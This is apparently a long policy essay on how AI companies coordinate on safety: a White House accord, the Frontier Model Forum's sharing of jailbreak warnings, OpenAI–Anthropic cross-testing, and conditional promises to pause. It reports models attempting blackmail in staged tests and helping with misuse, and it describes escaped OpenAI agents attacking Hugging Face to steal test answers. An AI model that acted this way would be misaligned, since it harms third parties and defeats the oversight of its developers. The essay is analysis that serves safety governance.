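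The order of the dates is another problem. The auditors arrive by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have nothing definite to audit against. The board committee could meet as soon as the standards are in place, before anyone has had time to see whether they work. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first board reviews will therefore probably show whether each company has set up the right offices, but provide much less evidence about whether its models are safe.

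Anthropic and OpenAI may find the auditor's deadline especially easy to meet, since they could present evaluators they already work with as the third layer. A company with no such arrangement has only four weeks to choose an auditor, agree on access to secret models and sign a contract, so it may be tempted to pick whichever auditor asks for the least.

Even with these weaknesses, the dates are an improvement on the September text, whose phrase "robust internal controls" could describe almost anything. On 1 January a journalist can ask six companies for the name of their auditor, and any company without one will have missed a deadline it publicly agreed to.

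### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" describes its legal status accurately enough. The National Law Review finds that the document creates no legal duty or penalty and provides for no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification.

The companies themselves made the accord's promise, since the text refers to "our companies", but the moral duty to keep it rests most heavily on the people who signed. A new chief executive might feel that duty less. Treaties deal with this problem by binding the state, which remains bound after a change of government. The government's side of the accord is weaker still, because Trump's signature does not commit the United States to do anything. A later president could dissolve the Force, leaving no official to ask the companies about deadlines,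 much as happened to the 2023 commitments in January 2025.

It is also unclear to whom the companies owe the duty. Unlike a party to a contract or treaty, Google has no recognised way to complain if, for example, Meta's auditor is too friendly. Google would probably never find out, because it has no access to the audit.

Some breaches of the accord are now easy to identify, such as having no auditor on 1 January. Weak controls are harder to call a breach, because "robust" has no agreed meaning. Outsiders would notice a successful hack sooner than a poor audit, although the hack might not count as a breach.

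A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment, the president's anger and perhaps a law. The signatories themselves said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The threat of a law can work if companies believe it. But AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that Trump promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, and a company might reasonably conclude that a federal law was unlikely while he was in office.

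Lying about compliance with the accord would carry more legal risk than failing to comply. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have public shareholders, and US securities law allows investors to sue over materially misleading statements. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk a lawsuit, even though the accord creates no legal duty to hire one.

### Does self-policing help or replace the law?

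The argument that the accord has some force rests mainly on who signed it and what followed. Executives who had little sympathy for warnings about AI signed on to outside audits, as did a president whose administration had distrusted the likely auditors. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Eastland treats the accord as a real shift in the administration's position.

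The president's attention also continued after the initial publicity. The Force met the companies a month after the November elections, when the accord was no longer useful for reassuring voters, and the meeting produced deadlines. No official body ever set deadlines for the 2023 commitments.

A company that depends on the president's goodwill has a reason to hire an auditor by December, but also a reason not to talk about pausing. Earlier in September, Trump had rebuked Amodei for pledging to slow development. At the White House he praised Amodei, then told him to "be careful" as Amodei stepped up to speak to reporters.

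Critics object less to the four layers themselves than to using them in place of law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's answer to the recent safety failures. Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord provides none of the three things that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told AP are needed to reduce the risks: legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself.

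The administration replies that law already exists. Trump mentioned the Justice Department and the FBI, and Sacks argued that existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an ordinary break-in, since a court can order compensation and the next company will take more care. Such laws are a poor answer to a disaster too large for any company to pay for, the case that worried Askell and colleagues.

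It is too early to tell whether the accord will delay legislation. It doesn't override any state's law, and California passed a law on audit standards the same month. It may help legislators, who can now propose audits and board oversight as measures the industry has already accepted. The National Law Review makes a similar point when it calls independent auditing the most interesting part of the text, because banks and listed companies already work under the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. But a member of Congress who opposes regulation can cite the accord as proof that none is needed.

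The Force had 120 days to write its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadlines.

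## Companies sharing warnings and testing each other's models

AI companies have also made agreements directly with one another, mostly to share warnings about security and to test models that are already on sale. Almost nothing enforces these agreements, but companies have used them anyway, probably because they require so little.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. A company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue for the 2025 financial year as $3 million, which is tiny compared with its members' budgets. Each member has one executive on the board. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security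 Collaboration* notes that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Forum.

One of the Frontier Model Forum's founding tasks was to give companies a trusted way to tell each other about risks. It spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what competitors could safely share, and all six members had signed an agreement by the end of March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the three kinds of information the agreement covers. The last column of the table suggests what a company might reveal about itself by sharing each kind.

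| Kind of information | Examples | What the sender might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards; poisoned training data | Its own model has a flaw |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into models or manipulate them, and how | Attackers have targeted it |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act on its own | How far its research has got |

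The agreement is voluntary, so each company decides what to send. The Forum first tested the idea on material that members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on threats it had found, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. It now runs a private channel, with rules meant to keep the contents confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has described these rules only in outline, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to a member that leaked a warning or used it for commercial advantage.

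The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the main public record of what members have shared. It reports that members exchanged information of the agreed kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and computer security. But the update does not give the number of warnings or describe any harm they prevented. All its examples concern defending models, and none involves a company warning its rivals that its own new model could do something dangerous.

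Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempted adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carried the full story. Distillation is a safety problem because the copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. US officials estimate that it also costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, so the companies had a good commercial reason to cooperate even if they cared nothing for safety.

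Just Security quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, as testifying that members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. The article comes from contributors to a bill that would ease those concerns, but Meserole had little reason to understate his own organisation's achievements. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he also asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share.

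In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This could matter more than sharing additional information among the same six companies, because a jailbreak that works on one model may well also work on a non-member's model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. The companies had shown each other their results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings.

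Anthropic and OpenAI each tested only models that the other had already released, using the API, which lets outside developers' software connect to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that block dangerous requests so that testers could see how the model itself would respond. Anthropic could not use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

Anthropic mainly wanted to find out what the models would do given the chance to cause harm. It had one Claude model invent situations and play the user, and another score the answers, usually without being told which model gave them. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than Anthropic expected, even with planning terrorist attacks, and often a direct request was enough. OpenAI's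 reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on most tests, and it was the only model that did not tend to flatter users or agree with them too easily. In a staged scenario with an opportunity for blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those for the others.

OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would follow a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, resist jailbreaks, avoid making up facts, and avoid deception. In one of the instruction tests, both models protected a secret password every time, as did o3. They scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini on a standard set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and found that the automatic grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. On hard factual questions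 without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made up more facts. To test for deception, OpenAI ran 13 staged tasks 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least, and overall the two companies' models showed almost no difference.

The results largely confirmed what OpenAI was already working on, though Anthropic had also tested for behaviour that OpenAI's own tests did not prioritise, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic learned about weaknesses in its own models and its testing tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had tested them with software built for Claude.

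Both companies warned against using the results to rank their models. Such a test can find a flaw the developer missed, but it can't show that one company is keeping a safety promise better than another unless both use the same tests with equal access. The testing also came too late to affect any decision to release these models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

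### Whether they did it again

Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected testing exercises with other companies to remain a small part of its testing. The exercises took a lot of organising and often required experience with models the testers did not know well. Anthropic thought that publishing its tests for anyone to use could help more developers.

In 2026 the two companies discussed a more formal arrangement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company API access to the other's commercially available models, provided it kept none of the other's data. Reports disagree about whether the talks continued. Rai wrote in September that the companies were still negotiating. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, placed the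 idea in "the recent past", before that summer's security incidents. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. None of these accounts describes a signed contract.

The proposal would have made the tests more binding, but they would not have revealed much more, because it still covered only models that any customer could use. It would still have been an unusually clear example of two AI companies owing each other a legal duty on safety.

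In a broader plan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Government regulators supervise FINRA, which can fine and expel its members. Without those powers, the new body would be closer to a second Frontier Model Forum, even if it copied FINRA's name and membership rules.

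### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The aim was for them to repair their own systems and widely used open-source software before attackers had similar tools.

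Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and a public report within 90 days. The partners would share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able", which leaves each free to share very little. Anthropic chooses the members and controls the model, so the project is more a set of access terms with a promise of cooperation than an agreement among equals. Anthropic could presumably cut off a partner that misused the model, a means of enforcement that the Forum lacks.

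The main complaint about the project concerns access to the model, which is valuable. Madhavi Singh, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, warned that the project could break US antitrust law. Google could secure its browser while smaller competitors waited, and the security company CrowdStrike got a tool that smaller security firms did not. OpenAI and Meta were also absent, and it was unclear how Anthropic had decided who qualified. Singh also recalled that OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as potentially too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the eventual release. Singh proposed that the companies ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement, as medical suppliers had done when they worked together during the COVID-19 pandemic.

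Anthropic replies that opening the model to everyone would also open it to attackers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that neither the company nor, as far as it knows, any other developer yet has safeguards strong enough for general release. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, which makes the comparison with GPT-2 hard to sustain. Anthropic also widened access in June, when it added about 150 organisations with operations in more than 15 countries, and in October, when it moved existing members into a larger programme that security professionals can apply to join.

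This is a good answer to the charge that the danger was a pretext, but it does not settle who should choose the members. Anthropic estimates that for most of the June partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such companies first is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it favours large companies over their small competitors. A Justice Department review would deal with part of this problem, as would the independent body that Anthropic has suggested might eventually run such projects, if it also chose the members.

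### Why these agreements need so little enforcement

Companies benefit from these arrangements almost immediately. A warning about a jailbreak lets the recipient fix its model that week, and a cross-test gives a company a free team of expert attackers. If a rival stops cooperating, the company loses some help but keeps its own security staff and its place in the market. Cooperation can also survive a dispute. According to SQ Magazine, OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint results even though Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of Anthropic's terms of service.

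Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a company gains 10 points from each warning it receives, loses 1 point for each warning it sends, and values every round half as much as the one before. If two companies send each other a warning every round, each gains 9 points a round, worth 18 in total (9 + 4.5 + 2.25 and so on). A company that receives warnings but sends none gains 10 points a round until the other notices and stops sending them for good. If the other has a one-in-nine chance of noticing in each round, the silent company also gets 18 on average. Sharing is therefore the better choice if the chance of noticing is higher than that.

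In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, staying careful earns 3 points a round, which is worth 6 in total with the same discount. Racing alone for one round and then facing a rival that races forever is also worth 6, with 5 from the first round and 1 from all later rounds combined. So even if cheating is certain to be detected after one round, it earns as much as staying careful, and any chance of escaping detection makes it the better choice.

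It helps that the bar for sharing is low, because companies can't easily notice when another member withholds a warning. Google can't easily tell whether Meta found no jailbreaks last month or found ten and didn't report them. Withholding them also wouldn't break a voluntary agreement, so the lack of publicly known breaches is weak evidence that members share everything important.

None of these arrangements requires a company to give up capability. The cross-test did not cover unreleased models, and the Forum's members can withhold any information they choose. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview, but it made that decision on its own and continued developing stronger models.

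Success at sharing warnings is therefore poor evidence that the same companies would keep a promise to slow down. Sharing them may still make such a promise easier to reach, since staff who have handled each other's secrets safely have some grounds for trust. The Forum's third category, reports of dangerous new capabilities, could help more directly because these reports also reveal progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can depend on rivals learning of each other's progress soon enough. But a company that is secretly racing has the most to lose by sending such a report. A promise to slow down would need to require these reports, and someone would need enough access to notice when a company withheld one.

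## Promises to slow down if others do

Slowing down puts a company at a far greater disadvantage than sharing a warning does, because rivals that keep going can take its customers and overtake it. AI companies that have promised to hold back have therefore usually made the promise depend on what their rivals do.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

An early example is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

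This promise required only that the rival be ahead and careful, not that it slow down too, so OpenAI could have ended a two-company race without getting any promise in return. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether its rival was careful enough, so two companies could sincerely make this promise to each other and each decide that the other did not deserve help.

In a later post on its plans for AGI, OpenAI cited the clause as one way its structure gave it good incentives. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the new principles the company published in April 2026. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a pause, but the new wording doesn't specify a trigger or a partner.

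### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised a pause that seemed not to depend on anyone else. PC Gamer quotes the early wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The May 2025 version was more exact. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until the security was in place.

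The policy always had an exception, though. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how it widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacked equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger.

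On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

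Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for changing its policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

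The new policy has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
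| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' protection, delaying as needed |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic has since made it clearer that it may also pause in other situations. In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This describes an attitude, and nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing.

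Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they think it better to drop a promise than to keep one that the company would not honour. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on risk. But they accept that releasing a dangerous model despite a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas the company will attract much less attention if it admits in a report that the risk is too high and then justifies the release. They worry, too, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

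### Matching caution and matching recklessness

Before February, Anthropic's policy set strong future safeguards as the default, which the company could lower if a rival was reckless. The default is now weaker safeguards, which the company must raise if all its rivals are careful. The two rules would often lead to the same result if companies could see each other's safeguards. But when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas before the strong ones would have. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the change of default may matter more than any of the promises in the table.

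Whether companies match their least careful or most careful rival also determines whether weak or strong safeguards spread. Suppose three companies each have safeguards rated 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and each may drop to the level of its least careful rival. If a newcomer arrives with safeguards rated 1, all three may drop to 1, although each would have been content to stay at 4. Now suppose instead that all four start at 1 and have promised to match their most careful rival. If one moves to 4, the other three must follow.

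Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards is close to this second kind, and Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy it. But the promise applies only when the safeguard would be no more of a burden to Anthropic than it was to the competitor, and it doesn't require Anthropic to slow down if a competitor does.

### June and July 2026

Anthropic came closer to such a promise on 4 June, when it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably "also did so". This is a prediction about the company's own behaviour, which is weaker than a commitment, and it depended on means of checking that did not exist. Anthropic undertook only to research such means and organise discussions. It said that a credible pause would need an agreed trigger, an agreed end and someone to settle disputes,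 but it proposed none of these.

The July attack on Hugging Face made the subject more urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing several models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards turned down. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days to steal the answers to the test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

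OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls, but by late July it had not confirmed whether the model had reached the threshold. A unilateral promise to pause can therefore fail for much the same reason as one that depends on other companies pausing, if the company that made it also decides whether its condition has been met.

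Employees of the leading companies published their statement on 28 July. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than newspapers reported at the time. They asked for government help with the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but the statement did not commit any company to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they only wanted the option to pause.

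The signatories also disagreed about how useful the option to slow down would be. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge. Each company could now see that senior people at its rivals wanted a way to slow down, and knew that its rivals could see the same about its own staff. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the tools for slowing down without waiting for the government.

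### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly building its own next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

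In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought a pause made little sense then because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that slowing down to allow an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

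1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks this would need government help, including a waiver from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which concerns access, not speed. The second and third are proposals for what companies and governments should do together.

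The heads of three rival companies replied within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman's promise in the last column comes from *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times).

| Who | Reply | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | To let in embedded evaluators as well |
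| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing specific |

Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. That removed one excuse for delay, but his definition of pacing makes it hard to hold him accountable. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI could meet that definition while releasing models more often than ever, and nobody outside the company knows how fast it could otherwise go.

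Little has visibly slowed since. The White House accord at the end of September contained no promise to slow down, and in November Amodei turned to outlining a law. No company has publicly named a training run or release that it delayed because a rival had agreed to do the same. The government imposed the clearest delays of 2026, and did so before the essay appeared. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those orders restricted who could use the models but did not stop either company from building the next ones.

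### When "I will if you will" works

In principle, a conditional promise is a good answer to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which two careful companies get 3 each, two racing companies get 1 each, and a careful company facing a racer gets 0. Suppose A promises to be careful if B is, and can see exactly what B does. Then A can't get 0. If B makes the same promise, both can be careful and get 3. If B refuses, both race and get 1, as they would have done anyway, so A loses nothing by making the promise.

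The result depends on A being able to see what B does. Suppose B appears to slow down, but has really done so only with probability *p*. A then gets 3*p* on average by slowing down too, compared with 1 if both race, so A should slow down only if it thinks *p* is more than one-third. B would get 5 by faking. Anthropic admits that this is a serious problem for AI, since a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo.

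Even perfectly honest companies can get stuck. Imagine that two of them publish these clauses:

- Company A: "We will pause training once Company B has verifiably paused."
- Company B: "We will pause training once Company A has verifiably paused."

If two companies each promise to pause training once the other has paused, neither has to go first. A year later both could still be training, even though both promises were sincere and neither company has broken its word. Anthropic's June statement could have this result if a rival copied it, because the words "also did so" leave unclear who must pause first.

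The companies could avoid waiting for each other to pause by making each promise depend on the other's signature instead. Each could promise, "We will pause on 1 March if the other company has signed this same promise by 1 February." Signing is quick, is easy for everyone to see and, by itself, requires a company to give up little. Many treaties similarly take effect once an agreed number of states have ratified them.

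The two promises must also cover the same companies. Suppose A would pause if B did, but B insists that a Chinese developer pause as well. If the Chinese developer refuses, B carries on, and so does A. A refusal is more likely when a pause depends on more companies. If it needs five developers and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about 33% of the time. Anthropic's condition is demanding in this way because it requires well-resourced labs in several countries to stop. A condition that covered fewer companies would be easier to meet, but more rivals would continue development.

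Finally, the companies need to agree on what counts as danger. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and described the threshold as difficult to put into practice. Two rivals with different models and tests will probably find it even harder to agree on a shared threshold.

A company can still go first without giving up much, which is why Askell and colleagues recommended small steps. Amodei's offer to admit evaluators is one such step. Anthropic can take it without losing its lead. The offer could also make a later promise to slow down more believable, but only if the evaluators can tell Anthropic's rivals what they find.

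### Doubts about motive, speed and China

Some critics see the calls for restraint as marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before its June statement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to delay the sale. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race, and the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set limits for everyone else.

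The best reply to the charge of marketing is Altman's statement that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Putting off a share sale costs a company more than posting agreement with Amodei, although it can do so without slowing its research. Karpf's point about revision is harder to answer, because Anthropic had removed its promise to pause only seven months before the essay. That is a good reason to judge these promises by what outsiders can check, whatever the motives behind them.

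Others think pacing is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that the coordination a slowdown requires was "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested that governments instead hold companies responsible for the risks and limit the electricity and water that data centres can use. Amodei replies that stopping would delay great benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that researchers need capable models to study.

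Amodei's own forecast somewhat weakens this reply. If dangerous swarms are 6 to 12 months away at full speed, developing at three-quarters of that speed would put them 8 to 16 months away, a gain of two to four months. Gaining a whole year would require half speed or less. Yet he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

The objection that carries most weight in Washington is that a slowdown would let China catch up. After the essay appeared, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in the companies' favour. But Sacks also warned that slowing down would help adversaries with no such scruples, so his argument would fault the companies whether or not they slowed down.

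Amodei accepts part of the objection, agreeing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies are six months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. In both cases, the slowdown delays American progress by six months in total, the length of the original lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require a lead at least that long, or China's agreement.

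The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out the effect of American progress on Chinese progress. Chinese developers that train their models on the answers of American models would have less to copy if the American models improved more slowly. American companies also have more computing power. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, and if that lead grew, American companies could slow down for longer without falling behind.

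## A contract to pause, and the antitrust law against it

A company that doubts its rivals' promises to slow down could ask them to sign a contract. The contract could define the danger that triggers a pause, name someone to decide whether that danger has appeared, and set a penalty for any company that doesn't pause. But it would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, one of the kinds of agreement that antitrust law treats most severely.

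### How a coordinated pause would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI published the best-developed scheme, *Coordinated pausing*, in 2023. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
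4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

A company that honestly reports a dangerous model loses less under this scheme than it would if it had promised to pause alone, because its rivals stop too.

The meaning of "similar" determines how much of its lead the honest company keeps. Suppose A is six months ahead of B when A's model fails a test, and the investigation takes three months. If B has to stop only when its own model becomes as capable as A's, B can work throughout the pause and cut the lead to three months. If B has to stop all its frontier training, A keeps its lead, but B stops because of a danger that its weaker models may not pose.

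Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in how firmly they commit a company to pausing.

| Version | What companies commit to | Who could act against a company that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Nothing; each decides for itself | Customers, staff and the press |
| Contract | To have an outsider test their models, tell each other about failures, and pause | The other companies, in court |
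| Shared auditor | To pause when an auditor they all use reports a failure, whether by their own model or a rival's | The auditor, under its separate contract with each company |
| Legal requirement | Whatever the law demands | A regulator or prosecutor |

Public pressure is easy to arrange but has a poor record. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) recalls that tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, yet no lab paused. Pressure also works only on what people can see. A company could sell a dangerous model privately to one large customer, and the public and its rivals might never find out.

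A shared auditor could see such a sale, and companies could show it secrets they would hide from one another. But it would be hard to keep every company with the same auditor. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would offer to do it, and a company facing an expensive pause would have reason to choose a more lenient auditor. The auditors would then need their own agreement about pausing. An auditor would also have to tell paying clients to stop earning money, and some of them might sue.

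A legal requirement would cover companies that would never sign an agreement. But a legislature has to pass it, and somebody has to keep its thresholds up to date as models improve.

### What a court could do with a pausing contract

For a contract to bind, each side generally has to give something in return for what it gets. Two companies can easily meet this requirement by exchanging promises to pause. The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. A duty to pause any model that scores above 60% on a named test would probably be definite enough, but a duty to pause "similar models" might not be unless the contract explained how to measure similarity.

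Suppose A and B agree to pause for six months, but B secretly keeps training and its new model reaches the market well before A's. An American court would normally award A enough money to put it where it would have been if B had kept its promise. A might argue that it would have made $3 billion a year in profit and now makes $2 billion. Its loss would then be $500 million if B's head start matters for six months, or $5 billion if it matters for five years. B would reply that its model was simply better and that A would have lost those customers anyway. A has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty, and nobody can observe what would have happened if B had kept its promise. A could therefore win the case and recover very little.

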